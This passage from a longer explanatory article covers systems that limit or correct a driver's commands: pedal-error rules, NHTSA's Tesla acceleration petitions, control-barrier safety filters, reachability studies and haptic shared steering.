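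The main doubt about the standard is whether it covers the most harmful crashes. Transport Canada compared it with recorder data from 14 real pedal-error crashes, and a summary of the department's *ACPE* (2026) reports that the standard would not have required the system to intervene in any of them. Canada's representative had earlier told a UN working party that it would require intervention in "only a few", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The sample is small, and investigators may be more likely to retrieve data from severe crashes than from bumps in car parks, so the figure doesn't show how many pedal errors the standard would catch overall. But a test with an obstacle 1.5 metres ahead of a stationary car has little bearing on a car travelling at 50 km/h, which covers 28 metres in two seconds.

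Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States asked in 2025 for a global technical regulation, a separate kind of UN rule that the United States also helps make. The group drafting it must decide whether to start from Regulation 175 as it stands or widen it. Transport Canada has proposed research on obstacles more than 1.5 metres away, on how fast drivers press the pedal, and on tests for false interventions. Korean researchers are collecting data on how quickly elderly drivers press the pedal in normal driving, because a system needs that baseline to detect an abnormal press. They do not expect results in 2026.

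Carmakers already sell cars with pedal-error systems that use sonar, cameras or radar, but as of May 2026 none was certified under Regulation 175, according to an industry list summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers define performance differently, so buyers cannot compare systems. For example, Elluswamy said in 2022 that Tesla's software was preventing about 40 crashes a day in which drivers had floored the accelerator by mistake. Tesla produced that figure itself, using its own judgement of which presses were mistakes and which would have ended in a crash.

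### NHTSA and the acceleration petitions

Some Tesla owners have reported that their cars accelerated when the pedal wasn't pressed. Members of the public can petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect, and the agency has now rejected three petitions about sudden acceleration in Teslas. The first, rejected in January 2021, cited 232 complaints, including 203 crashes, but NHTSA concluded that drivers had caused the incidents by pressing the wrong pedal, as Shepardson reported in *U.S. agency finds no defect in review of 662,000 Tesla vehicles*.

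The petitioner whose request NHTSA denied in March 2026 accepted that drivers were making mistakes but blamed the controls. Teslas slow down markedly when the driver lifts off the accelerator, because the motor recovers energy from the car's motion, so a driver can go a long way without touching the brake. The petitioner argued that this makes pedal errors more likely and proposed an interlock, a mechanism that withholds one function until the driver has done something else. Drivers would have to take their foot off the pedals occasionally and press the brake before the car came to a complete stop.

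NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), gives several reasons for refusing. Most makers of electric cars offer this style of driving. The agency found only a handful of collisions that might fit the theory, in which the cars had "responded appropriately to control inputs by their drivers". It also knew of no evidence that the interlock would have prevented the reported incidents.

This does not count against pedal-error control. The proposed interlock was meant to keep drivers in the habit of using the brake and would not have checked whether a particular press made sense. NHTSA's finding that the cars responded appropriately means only that they followed the pedal inputs. A car that drives into a wall because its driver floored the accelerator has responded appropriately in this sense, whether or not it should have obeyed.

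The third petition, which NHTSA denied on 4 December 2026, blamed the electronics. According to *Tesla Sudden Acceleration Should Be Investigated, Alleges Petition*, the petitioner argued that heavy demands on the car's 12-volt supply could raise the recorded pedal position without anyone touching the pedal. If that were true, the car's log alone could not establish whether the driver had pressed it. In response to the earlier petition, Tesla said that each pedal has two independent position sensors and that the motor shuts down if there are errors.

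NHTSA found no basis for linking the theory to the reported incidents, and concluded that driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, was the likely cause. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* quotes the agency's closing summary, which does not discuss interlocks, though a fuller notice is due. The file lists 336 complaints, with 250 crashes or fires, 94 injuries and three deaths, according to AutoSpies' *Feds Slam The Door On Tesla Sudden Acceleration Claims* (2026). ABC Money's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Acceleration Petition on 2.2m Cars* (2026) rightly notes that denying a petition does not rule out a fault in the car in some incidents.

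If NHTSA is right, though, the case for pedal-error control becomes stronger, because drivers will go on pressing the wrong pedal even in cars that work perfectly. If the cause were an electronic fault, Tesla could end the problem by repairing it.

### The argument over the last word

The case for letting the machine refuse a command has four premises:

1. Drivers almost never intend certain commands, such as full power from a standstill towards a wall a metre away.
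2. The car can recognise these commands while there is still time to act.
3. The driver often cannot correct the mistake in time.
4. Refusing a command the driver did intend does less harm than obeying one the driver did not.

The first premise is hard to dispute as long as the list of commands stays short. The evidence on timing supports the third, at least for the drivers with under two seconds to a collision. The other two depend on the situation, and a simple calculation shows how. Let $p$ be the probability that the command is a mistake, $H_o$ the harm of obeying a mistaken command, and $H_r$ the harm of refusing an intended one. Refusing does less expected harm when:

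$$p\,H_o > (1-p)\,H_r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{H_r}{H_r + H_o}$$

When a driver presses the accelerator in front of a shop window, wrongly refusing the command annoys the driver briefly, while wrongly obeying it may kill someone inside. If wrongly obeying is 99 times as harmful as wrongly refusing, the machine should refuse whenever the chance that the driver pressed the wrong pedal is above 1%. If wrongly refusing is 99 times as harmful, the machine should refuse only when that chance is above 99%.

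People who want the driver to have the final say may still object that a driver sometimes needs full power to escape. Someone may have to get out of the path of a truck, or away from an attacker, and the car's sensors may not detect the danger. These emergencies are rare, but so are pedal errors, and refusing the driver's command in such an emergency could be fatal. The objection is strongest against systems that work at any speed. It is weaker when the car is stationary and facing a wall, because full power toward the wall seldom helps anyone escape.

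Sensors also make mistakes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, France asked about false interventions when Japan presented its proposal to a UN working party in 2022. A false refusal in a car park does little harm, but a car that loses power while crossing a busy road may stop in front of oncoming traffic. Widening the standard to cover moving cars would catch more of the serious errors but also make false refusals more dangerous.

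The third objection concerns responsibility. If the driver's command always prevails, the driver answers for the result. Once a machine can refuse commands, people can blame its manufacturer for wrong refusals and for failures to refuse. This is a real difficulty, but keeping the driver in charge does not remove it. In Katy the driver's command prevailed, yet the driver faces a criminal charge and Tesla faces a lawsuit. Recording each command and intervention would at least show who did what, though it would not settle what the machine should have done.

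Katy also exposes a gap in the case for refusal, which assumes that the driver has made a mistake. Suppose a driver deliberately accelerates to 70 mph on a residential street. The usual reason for deferring to drivers is that they know what they want, but here other people bear much of the risk and have not agreed to it. Limiting power there could be justified without working out whether the driver meant to press the pedal. But the limit would then be a compulsory speed limiter, and defenders of pedal-error control would have to argue for it as one. It would also have to allow for the rare driver with a good reason to speed.

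A car with a Level 2 system may have a map of the road and a planned route, which give it better information for judging a press of the accelerator than a parking sensor has. But the driver can also use the accelerator to override the automation. The designers would therefore need to distinguish a command to drive faster than planned from a command to continue past the end of the road, even though the computer receives both as pressure on the same pedal.

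### A car on a rail crossing

Suppose a car stalls on a level crossing. The barriers come down, one of them a metre and a half in front of the car, and a train is approaching. The driver gets the engine going again and floors the accelerator to break through. Railway safety campaigns commonly advise this, since the barriers are usually weak enough to break. (If the car will not start, there is no command to refuse, and everyone should get out and away from the track.)

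A system that uses only the pedal position, the speed and the distance to an obstacle cannot distinguish this situation from the one that Regulation 175 tests. The car is stationary, there is something 1.5 metres ahead, and the accelerator is fully pressed. The sensors might miss a thin barrier, in which case the car would drive off normally, but nobody should have to rely on that.

If the system detects the barrier, the outcome depends on how it meets the standard. One approved design could keep the car from touching the barrier, leaving it on the track. Another could let the car hit the barrier at 8 km/h. With steady acceleration, the car with the second design would reach the barrier after about 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds if it accelerated at 4 m/s² without intervention. The half-second delay is tolerable if the car then gets enough power to push through, but the test does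 not cover what happens after the impact.

If the car is instead waiting in front of the closed barrier and the driver presses the accelerator by mistake, obeying the command puts the car in front of the train, and refusing it saves the driver. The pedal, speed and distance are the same as before, so no pedal threshold can be right for both cars. The system would have to work out correctly, from a map or a camera, which side of the barrier the track is on.

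An override could help the trapped driver if a mistaken driver is unlikely to trigger it. Holding the pedal down for longer is a poor trigger, because mistaken drivers do that too. Lifting the foot off the pedal and pressing again is better, since it gives a mistaken driver a chance to find the brake, though some would hit the accelerator a second time. A separate button would be a clearer sign of intent, but a frightened driver would have to know about it and find it with a train coming.

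The crossing is therefore a good argument against refusing the driver's command outright, but a much weaker one against briefly limiting power. A brief limit that the driver can easily cancel protects the waiting driver from most of a sudden lunge and still lets the trapped driver escape. It will fail some drivers in each position. How many depends on what drivers do when their car does not respond, which designers would have to test.

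### Refusing the driver altogether

American law already calls for a much broader kind of refusal. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, passed in 2021, directs NHTSA to require impaired-driving prevention technology in new passenger cars. The technology must detect impairment passively, without making the driver blow into a tube. It may monitor how the person drives, check whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or both. If it detects impairment, it must prevent or limit the car's operation.

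Pedal-error control rejects a single command, whereas impairment detection can reject every command from a driver it classes as impaired. The great advantage of an alcohol sensor is that it can act before the car moves, so a refusal leaves the car safely parked. Even then, a wrong refusal could strand someone fleeing a fire or a violent partner. A system that detects impairment from the driving itself has to act on a moving car, and cutting the power on a motorway would create a new danger.

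A detector that stops drunk drivers would need to be extremely accurate. If it stopped one sober trip in a thousand, a sober person who makes three trips a day would be stranded about once a year. Carmakers would face complaints from millions of sober drivers, and some of those drivers would look for ways to disable the detector.

The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule and allows carmakers two to three years after that to comply. In December 2023 NHTSA published an advance notice, which asks for information before the agency proposes a rule, but at the start of 2026 it had still not proposed one. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", although the law does not provide for anyone to shut a car down remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted down an attempt to cut off funding for the requirement.

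## Safety filters that correct a driver's steering and braking

A safety filter is an algorithm between the driver's controls and the car. It checks whether each command would leave the car at least one safe way to continue. If so, the filter passes the command unchanged, however strange it looks. If not, the filter changes it, ideally by as little as possible. Unlike a pedal-error system, which has to work out whether the driver meant to press the accelerator, a safety filter does not have to infer what the driver intended.

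If a driver jerks the wheel to the left on an empty three-lane road, the car can easily recover, so the filter does nothing. With a lorry alongside, the same movement could make a collision unavoidable, so the filter reduces it. Neither decision depends on why the driver turned the wheel, so a filter can catch many kinds of mistake. However, it needs much more information about the road and what the car can do than a system that looks for only one kind.

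Engineers have mostly used safety filters to check software, for instance in self-driving cars, walking robots and drones. Filters that check a person are still rare, according to *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025).

### Toyota's Guardian

Toyota presented the idea to the public in 2019 under the name Guardian. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), Pratt compared it to a modern fighter jet, whose pilot moves a stick while a computer translates the movement into commands that keep the aircraft within safe limits. A Guardian driver would feel fully in control most of the time, but near the edge of the "safety envelope" the machine would start nudging the car back. Pratt stressed that the envelope was "not a discrete on-off switch" between human and machine.

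The demonstrations went beyond emergency braking. In one, a car pulled out suddenly from behind a row of parked vehicles, too late for any car to stop in its lane, and Guardian steered into the next lane and back. In another, engineers recreated a three-car crash that one of their test cars had recorded on a Californian motorway, and Guardian's best option was to accelerate out of the way. The company ran these demonstrations itself on closed tracks, and Pratt gave no figures for how often the system failed or intervened needlessly.

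Toyota explained in a press release for the same event why a car is harder to protect than a jet. The limits depend on how the car handles, what its sensors perceive around it, and how everything around it is predicted to move next.

Pratt promised that Toyota would build Guardian and offer it to other carmakers. It was also to be standard on the e-Palette, a shuttle for fleet operators, where it would check whatever self-driving system the operator had chosen. Three years later, Toyota (2022) still described Guardian as a subject of research and development. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration*, an account of a later talk, reports that the institute was still refining it. The version described in that talk took over from a driver who had fallen asleep, stopped the car, and could later offer control back. This is closer to traded control than to a small correction at the edge of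 an envelope. In late 2023 the institute showed reporters its research cars at a racetrack, and Robotics and Automation News (2023) described the team's aim as active safety with a highly engaged driver, rather than robotaxis.

Toyota's latest plan uses a similar check on driving by software rather than by a person. From 2028 it intends to sell cars that can drive hands-free on ordinary roads, with artificial intelligence making more of the decisions and a rule-based system intercepting dangerous ones, according to MotorBox's *Toyota sviluppa la guida autonoma di Livello 4*. Loupia (2026), in *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028*, also describes an AI driver held within guardrails. Neither report links the plan to Guardian, though Guardian was also meant to check the software's driving on the e-Palette. The person behind the wheel would still have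 to supervise. Toyota plans to market the system as "Level 2++", which is not a level on the SAE scale.

### The barrier condition

To build a filter, an engineer needs a number, $h$, that measures how much safety margin is left. The safe set is all situations in which $h$ is zero or more, and the filter's task is to keep the car inside it.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a natural choice is the gap that would remain if the driver braked fully from this moment on. With a distance $d$ to the obstacle, a speed $v$ and a maximum braking rate $a$:

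$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 39.1 metres to stop. If it is 60 metres from a stopped car, $h$ is 60 − 39.1 = 20.9 metres.

A filter could simply wait until $h$ reached zero. A control barrier function (the technical name for an $h$ used in this way) allows it to act earlier and more gently. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens as $h$ shrinks:

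$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The designer chooses the constant $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, $h$ may fall at up to 20.9 metres a second when $h$ is 20.9 metres, but at only 2 metres a second when $h$ is 2 metres. When $h$ is zero, it may not fall at all, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there.

To apply the condition, the filter has to know how a command affects $h$. Let $u$ be the acceleration the driver commands, with braking counted as negative. The distance shrinks at the rate $v$, while accelerating lengthens the stopping distance, so:

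$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{v\,u}{a}$$

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for $u$ gives the highest acceleration the filter will allow:

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the driver presses the accelerator to request +2 m/s², which would make $h$ fall at 31.3 metres a second. With $\alpha = 1$, the limit is 20.9 metres a second, so the filter cuts the acceleration to −1.3 m/s², which is light braking. Even holding a steady speed would break the condition, since $h$ would fall at 25 metres a second. With $\alpha = 2$, the limit is 41.9 metres a second, so the filter allows the driver's command.

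It does not pass for long. The table shows what happens if the driver keeps asking for +2 m/s².

| Filter | When it first acts | Gap at that moment | What the driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ | At once | 60 m | −1.3 m/s², then steadily harder braking |
| $\alpha = 2$ | After 0.16 s | 56 m | A gradual change from +2 m/s² to braking |
| Last moment ($h = 0$) | After 0.65 s | 43 m | A jump from +2 to −8 m/s² |

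With $\alpha = 1$, the braking grows to about 5 m/s² after one second and 6.5 m/s² after two. In this idealised calculation all three filters only just prevent the crash, because $h = 0$ allows the car to stop with its bumper touching the obstacle. A real design would subtract a margin.

So if the model is right, the choice of $\alpha$ affects how the intervention feels and how much freedom the driver has, but not whether the car is safe. A small $\alpha$ gives smooth but more frequent corrections. At 60 metres the driver is still 2.4 seconds from the stopped car and may be about to change lanes, in which case braking is a nuisance. The last-moment filter does not brake at that point, but if the driver has not noticed the stopped car, it later brakes fully without any build-up.

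### Counting every way out

The filter in this example accounts only for braking, but a driver can often still swerve when it is too late to stop. At 25 m/s, the 0.8-second swerve from the emergency-braking example takes about 20 metres, so a car 30 metres from the obstacle can still avoid it if the next lane is free, even though a filter that ignores steering would classify the collision as unavoidable.

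Reachability analysis is the mathematics for counting every escape. It starts from a margin $g$, which is positive while nothing has gone wrong and negative once the car has hit something or left the road. The value $V$ of a situation $x$ is the worst margin the car will experience from then on if it is driven as well as possible:

$$V(x) = \min\{\,g(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\,\}$$

Here $f(x,u)$ is the situation one time step after command $u$. The value $V$ is the smaller of the current margin and the best value that any command can reach at the next step. If $V$ is zero or more, a safe continuation exists. If the car can only brake as it approaches a stationary obstacle, and $g$ is the distance to that obstacle, then $V$ is the gap left after a full stop, which is the $h$ of the worked example.

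The formula refers to itself, so a computer has to solve it for all situations together, and the work grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a situation. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit for the best exact methods at about six quantities. One car already needs six: two coordinates for position, its heading, two components of speed and its rate of turning. Other cars add more. Engineers can instead write a simpler $h$ by hand, as in the braking example, but this often rules out situations from which the car could still escape.

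### The racing-simulator study

Oh and colleagues got around the limit by training a neural network to estimate the value. They tested the resulting filter on 83 people in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. Toyota Research Institute, where several of the researchers work, partly funded the work.

The margin $g$ was the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest other car, whichever was smaller. The network received 133 numbers describing the car's recent motion, the track ahead and the nearest opponent, and learned by trial and error to predict the worst margin that would follow from any given command. A second network learned the best emergency manoeuvre. Training took more than three weeks on one computer, largely because the simulator runs only in real time.

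The simulator resets a crashed car to a standstill, and the network learns little from a stationary car because it is safe. The researchers therefore had other programs bring the car up to speed and then push it into danger before each round of learning. In some rounds they held the throttle fully open to imitate drivers who miss the braking point before a corner.

While a person drives, the filter estimates $Q(x,u)$, the value that would remain after command $u$, and requires:

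$$Q(x,u) \ge \gamma V(x)$$

This is the barrier condition in steps instead of continuous time. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.7, so if the current value is 10, a command passes if the next value is at least 7. At 30 steps a second, this corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 11 per second, which lets drivers go much closer to the limit than the values in the worked example. If the driver's command fails, the filter tries 2,000 mixtures of that command and the emergency manoeuvre, and applies the passing mixture nearest to the driver's command. The researchers also tried searching all possible commands, which might find one nearer still, but errors in the learned value made the results less safe.

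They divided the participants, staff and students at their university, into three groups of similar experience. Most had driven a car but never raced. One group of 29 had this filter, another 29 had a last-moment filter built on the same learned value, and 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten in their assigned condition and five more without help. Before the middle session, all three groups heard only that they might receive assistance, so that expecting help would affect them equally. Arrows on the screen showed when and by how much a filter changed the steering or the pedals.

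The table gives the results for the smooth filter in the middle session. "No clear difference" means that any difference was not statistically significant.

| | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often | No clear difference |
| Hitting the other car | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Feeling in control | No clear difference | Stronger |
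| Feeling that the drive was smooth | No clear difference | Stronger |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

Both filters used the same estimate of danger. The smooth filter intervened for 30% of the session, against 20% for the last-moment filter, yet its drivers felt more in control. Its changes to the driver's input were smaller, averaging 0.18 against 0.31 on a scale where each control runs from −1 to 1. People apparently mind frequent small corrections less than less frequent large ones, at least when arrows on a screen explain them.

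The comparison with no filter is weaker evidence. The researchers conclude that their filter does not compromise the driver's sense of control, but the unassisted group gave the highest average rating, and with 25 to 29 people in a group, the study could easily have missed a modest loss. The questions also didn't separate interference by the filter from a driver's own loss of control over the car. One asked whether the vehicle had sometimes not done what the driver wanted, and a beginner who skids off a corner without any filter could well say yes.

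The filter also did not clearly reduce collisions. The researchers suggest this is partly because they trained it without assuming that the other car might deliberately cause a crash. A filter that assumed this would never let two cars race side by side. They also think the collision count for unassisted drivers may be too low, because many who overtook at reckless speeds left the track before they could hit anyone.

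In the last session, which had no filter, both filter groups drove slower laps than they had with the filter, while the unassisted group kept improving. These differences were not statistically significant, but they fit the worry that people who rely on a filter learn less about driving. Twenty minutes in a simulator cannot show how years of using such a filter would affect an ordinary driver. The simulator's seat also did not move, so participants did not feel the braking.

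### A test in a real car

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, applied reachability analysis on a closed road. They first estimated the set of situations in which no steering or braking can prevent a collision. For this they used more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by four drivers, which they expanded artificially into 31 million samples. They then trained a controller to steer the car away from those situations.

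Their design blends the driver's steering with the machine's rather than acting as a strict filter. The machine's weight grows when the car is close to the set of lost situations and the driver is not steering away. The driver always keeps some influence, which can be a weakness. If the machine has a weight of 0.6 and steers 10 degrees while the driver holds the wheel straight, the car gets 6 degrees, even if that is not enough.

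In the main test, a full-size electric car travelled at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) in poor visibility, and the system detected an obstacle when its edge was 15 metres away. With the new controller, the car swerved less to avoid it than in a comparison run and travelled 4.5 metres farther in six seconds. Every calculation finished within the 10 milliseconds available, although reachability is often considered too slow for a moving car.

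Braking alone could have stopped the car before the obstacle, but the researchers had chosen to leave the pedals to the driver. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 12.5 m/s stops in just under 10 metres, so an automatic brake would have worked if it acted within 0.4 seconds.

A harder test with two drivers started when a collision was almost inevitable, and driver and machine both steered and braked. Neither driver hit the obstacle when using the new controller, but one scraped its side when using an older method. This shows the system can work in a real car, but two drivers are far too few to estimate how often it would.

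The simulations provide more evidence about reliability. When the simulated driver responded weakly, the new controller succeeded in 93.4% of runs, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% for two other methods. The paper calls staying out of the lost set a "hard constraint", yet about one in fifteen of these runs failed. The researchers enforced the constraint during training with a large penalty, which teaches the controller to avoid the lost set but, unlike the barrier condition, does not check each command before the car carries it out.

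### When the machine's own actions move the limits

A filter assesses safety from the car's behavior, which depends partly on the machine. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in a simulated F-16 fighter, where a pilot and an automatic assistant both move the elevator, the surface that raises or lowers the nose. The filter checks only the assistant. It keeps the pilot's workload, calculated from how large and rapid the pilot's commands are, between an upper and a lower limit.

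An earlier version of the filter computed these limits from the actual flight as it unfolded. The researchers then gave the assistant a fault that made its command drift further and further off. The bad commands changed the flight, which shifted the limits, so the filter kept accepting bad commands.

To fix this, they run a model of the pilot flying alone alongside the real flight, and the filter sets the workload limits from this model, which the assistant cannot influence. A further barrier keeps the real flight close to the modelled one. The researchers tested four faults: a drifting command, a frozen one, one with its sign reversed, and one amplified 35 times. Without the filter, these faults raised the error in following the target pitch by 8% to 77% compared with the pilot flying alone. With the filter, the error stayed within 14% of the pilot's own in every case. However, the filter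 also holds back an assistant that is working properly. Good assistance cut the error by 30% without the filter but by only 13% with it.

No person flew in these simulations, and nobody has shown the same failure in a car. But some car designs have a similar loop. The formula published by Zhao and colleagues gives the machine more authority as the car gets closer to an unavoidable collision, which it treats as evidence that the driver is coping badly. If faulty machine steering caused the danger, the formula would still count it against the driver and could give the machine more authority. A driver who steered correctly against the fault would regain some authority, since the formula also rewards good steering, but a driver who hesitated would not.

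The F-16 remedy would be hard to apply to cars in traffic. The simulation specifies the target the pilot is trying to follow, whereas a car would have to estimate where its driver would have gone without help. Uzun and Yildiz also assume a well-trained pilot who can fly the aircraft alone, so switching the assistant off always satisfies the limits. But switching off a filter meant to correct a driver would leave the driver's mistake in place.

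### What the guarantees assume

A barrier function comes with a proof that the car will stay in the safe set. The proof applies to the values the computer uses, which can differ from actual conditions on the road.

The sensors have to detect the obstacle and measure its distance accurately. If they miss the stopped car, $h$ is very large and every command passes. Even if they only overestimate distances by 10%, a last-moment filter at a steady 25 m/s starts braking 35.5 metres from the obstacle when it needs 39.1, and the car hits it at 27 km/h. A filter with a small $\alpha$ tolerates such errors better because it starts braking earlier.

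The filter also needs an accurate model of the car. The worked example assumes braking at 8 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4, the stopping distance from 25 m/s is 78 metres, so at 60 metres the true $h$ is −18 metres. The filter with $\alpha = 2$, still assuming 8, would let the driver accelerate. Even if the car braked fully at once, it would hit the obstacle at 43 km/h. A filter must therefore estimate the grip before anyone has braked hard enough to measure it. Oh and colleagues avoided this difficulty by running every session on one dry track in ideal weather, with tyres that did not wear.

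The assumptions about other road users are the hardest to get right. For example, two cars with equally good brakes may be travelling at 25 m/s, 20 metres apart. If the filter assumes that the front car can do no worse than brake, $h$ is 20 metres, because the rear car can brake just as hard (ignoring the delay before it reacts). If the filter assumes that the front car could hit something and stop dead, $h$ is −19 metres. The filter would then require a gap of at least 39 metres, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into it. On a two-way road, a filter that allowed for every possible movement of an oncoming car could hardly let the driver use the road. Designers therefore have to decide which behaviour is reasonable to expect, and the guarantee no longer holds if someone behaves worse. It also doesn't hold once $h$ is negative. When a child runs out ten metres ahead of a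 fast car, there may be no command that satisfies the condition, and the filter can only reduce the harm.

Using a value learned by a network adds the assumption that the network learned it correctly. Oh and colleagues state that their theoretical guarantee depends on this assumption and that verifying it was not the focus of their work. Their filter's near-zero failures are an experimental result on the track where it was trained.

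A system that warns the driver first and brakes only if the warning fails must also predict how the driver will respond. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), derive a simple model of human behaviour from a program that simulates human thinking, then search for a control strategy that stays safe whatever the modelled human does. Any such strategy is guaranteed to work only for people who behave as the model does, so they propose testing it against the full simulation and refining the model wherever the strategy fails. They had not yet applied this refinement step in their driving example.

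A filter that can replace any of the driver's commands needs no such model, but only if the car carries out the command the filter chooses. The racing simulator and Zhao and colleagues' steer-by-wire car meet that condition, but in most cars a driver who feels the correction in the steering wheel can push back against it.

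## Steering shared through the wheel

In haptic shared control, an electric motor turns the steering column while the driver holds the wheel. This is designed to let the driver feel what the machine is doing and either resist it or go along with it. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that carmakers already sell a basic form of this, lane-keeping assistance that adds torque while the driver's hands are on the wheel. Unlike a safety filter, a haptic controller may push gently towards its own planned path for the whole drive, even while the driver is steering safely.

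### Stiffness and authority

Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model the driver's arms and the motor as two springs attached to the same wheel. Each spring pulls the wheel towards a target angle, and pulls harder the further away the wheel is:

$$\tau_d = K_d(\theta_d - \theta), \qquad \tau_a = K_a(\theta_a - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the actual angle of the wheel, $\theta_d$ is the angle the driver is aiming for, and $\theta_a$ is the machine's target. $K_d$ and $K_a$ are the stiffnesses of the arms and the motor, in newton metres (N·m) of torque per radian (57 degrees). The full model also includes inertia and damping, which matter while the wheel is moving. Once it settles, and leaving out the road's own pull on the wheel, the two torques cancel:

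$$\theta = \frac{K_d\,\theta_d + K_a\,\theta_a}{K_d + K_a}$$

This is the same blending formula as for steer-by-wire cars, with the machine's authority $\lambda$ equal to $K_a/(K_a+K_d)$, but here the driver and the software both set $\lambda$. Without pressing a button, a driver can take authority from the motor by gripping harder, using both hands or tensing the arms, all of which raise $K_d$, and can give it back by relaxing.

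Designers can also cap the motor's torque in software, and this setting largely determines whether a driver can overpower the motor. In *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), a simulator study with 15 drivers, the cap was 5 N·m so that the driver could always override the guidance. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) used the same cap, although its steering system could produce 70 N·m. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, 5 N·m feels like a 2.7-kilogram weight hanging from the rim, and 70 N·m like 38 kilograms.

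### Passing an obstacle on different sides

Suppose an obstacle is in the middle of the road, with room on both sides. The driver aims to turn the wheel 30 degrees left, and the machine's target is 30 degrees right. The table gives the formula's results for four combinations of stiffness.

| Driver's stiffness (N·m/rad) | Motor's stiffness (N·m/rad) | Where the wheel settles | Torque each side applies |
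|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Straight ahead | 2.1 N·m |
| 12 (driver grips harder) | 4 | 15° left | 3.1 N·m |
| 4 | 1 (motor yields) | 18° left | 0.8 N·m |
| 1 (driver relaxes) | 4 | 18° right | 0.8 N·m |

In the first row, either swerve alone would clear the obstacle, but the average of the two takes the car straight into it. Izadi and Ghasemi simulated almost this case, with equal stiffness for driver and machine, and the wheel barely moved.

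The last column shows the conflict torque, which the driver and motor apply against each other. This takes effort, but it lets the driver feel at once that the machine is steering the other way. The driver can't tell from the torque alone why the machine disagrees. The software may have missed the gap on the left, or it may have detected a motorcycle there that the driver has not seen, in which case gripping harder is the wrong response.

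*Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) distinguishes disagreements about the manoeuvre, like this one, from disagreements about the path, where driver and machine both steer to overtake but follow different lines. Averaging their steering is less dangerous when they disagree only about the path, since a line between two safe lines on the same side of an obstacle usually clears it too.

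### When one of the two misses the obstacle

In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) tested how well driver and machine cover for each other. Eleven people steered a simulated military vehicle at a fixed 10 metres a second along a track with ten obstacles, which came into view 40 metres ahead. On each run, the researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and another two from the machine.

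The experiment compared three arrangements. With shared steering, the driver and the motor both acted on the wheel throughout. With the button handover, the machine steered until the driver took full control by pressing a button on the wheel. In the third, the driver steered, and the machine took over with a stiffer motor setting when it predicted a collision. The table shows how many obstacles the vehicle hit.

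| Who could detect the obstacle | Shared steering | Button handover | Machine takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and machine | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Only the driver | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Only the machine | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
| All obstacles | 6 of 330 | 10 of 330 | 22 of 330 |

Shared steering had the fewest hits overall, but when the machine missed an obstacle, it had two hits compared with one for the button, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In these cases, drivers swerved less widely with shared steering, typically straying 2.9 metres from the centre line, compared with 3.2 metres after pressing the button. They also started to swerve about 0.14 seconds earlier, but that difference was not statistically significant.

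The only clear difference in hits was in the third arrangement. When the machine tried to steer around an obstacle that the driver could not see, drivers often would not let go of the wheel and kept the vehicle on course for a collision. This is a serious problem for any verifier that acts through the steering wheel, because the driver who most needs the correction can see no reason to accept it. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that steer-by-wire would change this result, since the car could swerve without moving the driver's hands.

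Working together also created errors. The drivers and the machine each avoided every obstacle they could detect when working alone, but in the shared arrangements they hit 9 of 594 obstacles that both could detect. This happened although the planning software was designed to reduce conflict by recalculating its path every 0.3 seconds from the current angle of the wheel, to fit in with what the driver was already doing.

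The drivers were probably more vigilant in the experiment than they would be on the road, because they knew that the machine would miss two obstacles on every run. Using a button for the all-or-nothing handover may also have put it at a disadvantage, since in many cars the driver can override the automation just by turning the wheel.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared shared steering with traded steering, in which either the driver or the machine steers. Their 24 drivers, in virtual-reality headsets, overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h. On every automated run, the machine's path cut across a motorcycle, a silent failure that only the driver's steering could correct. In the traded version, the motor released the wheel as soon as the driver applied 0.2 N·m, and began to resume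 steering once the driver had stayed below that for a second. In the shared version, the motor kept applying torque while the driver steered.

With shared steering, the drivers reacted 1.3 standard deviations sooner and their peak torque was 0.6 standard deviations lower. The shortest time to collision with the motorcycle was about a third of a standard deviation longer. The difference in reaction time may be partly an artefact, because under shared steering the researchers timed the reaction from the start of conflict torque, some of which can come from a hand passively resisting the moving wheel. The longer time to collision does not have this weakness, and it suggests a real but modest gain in safety.

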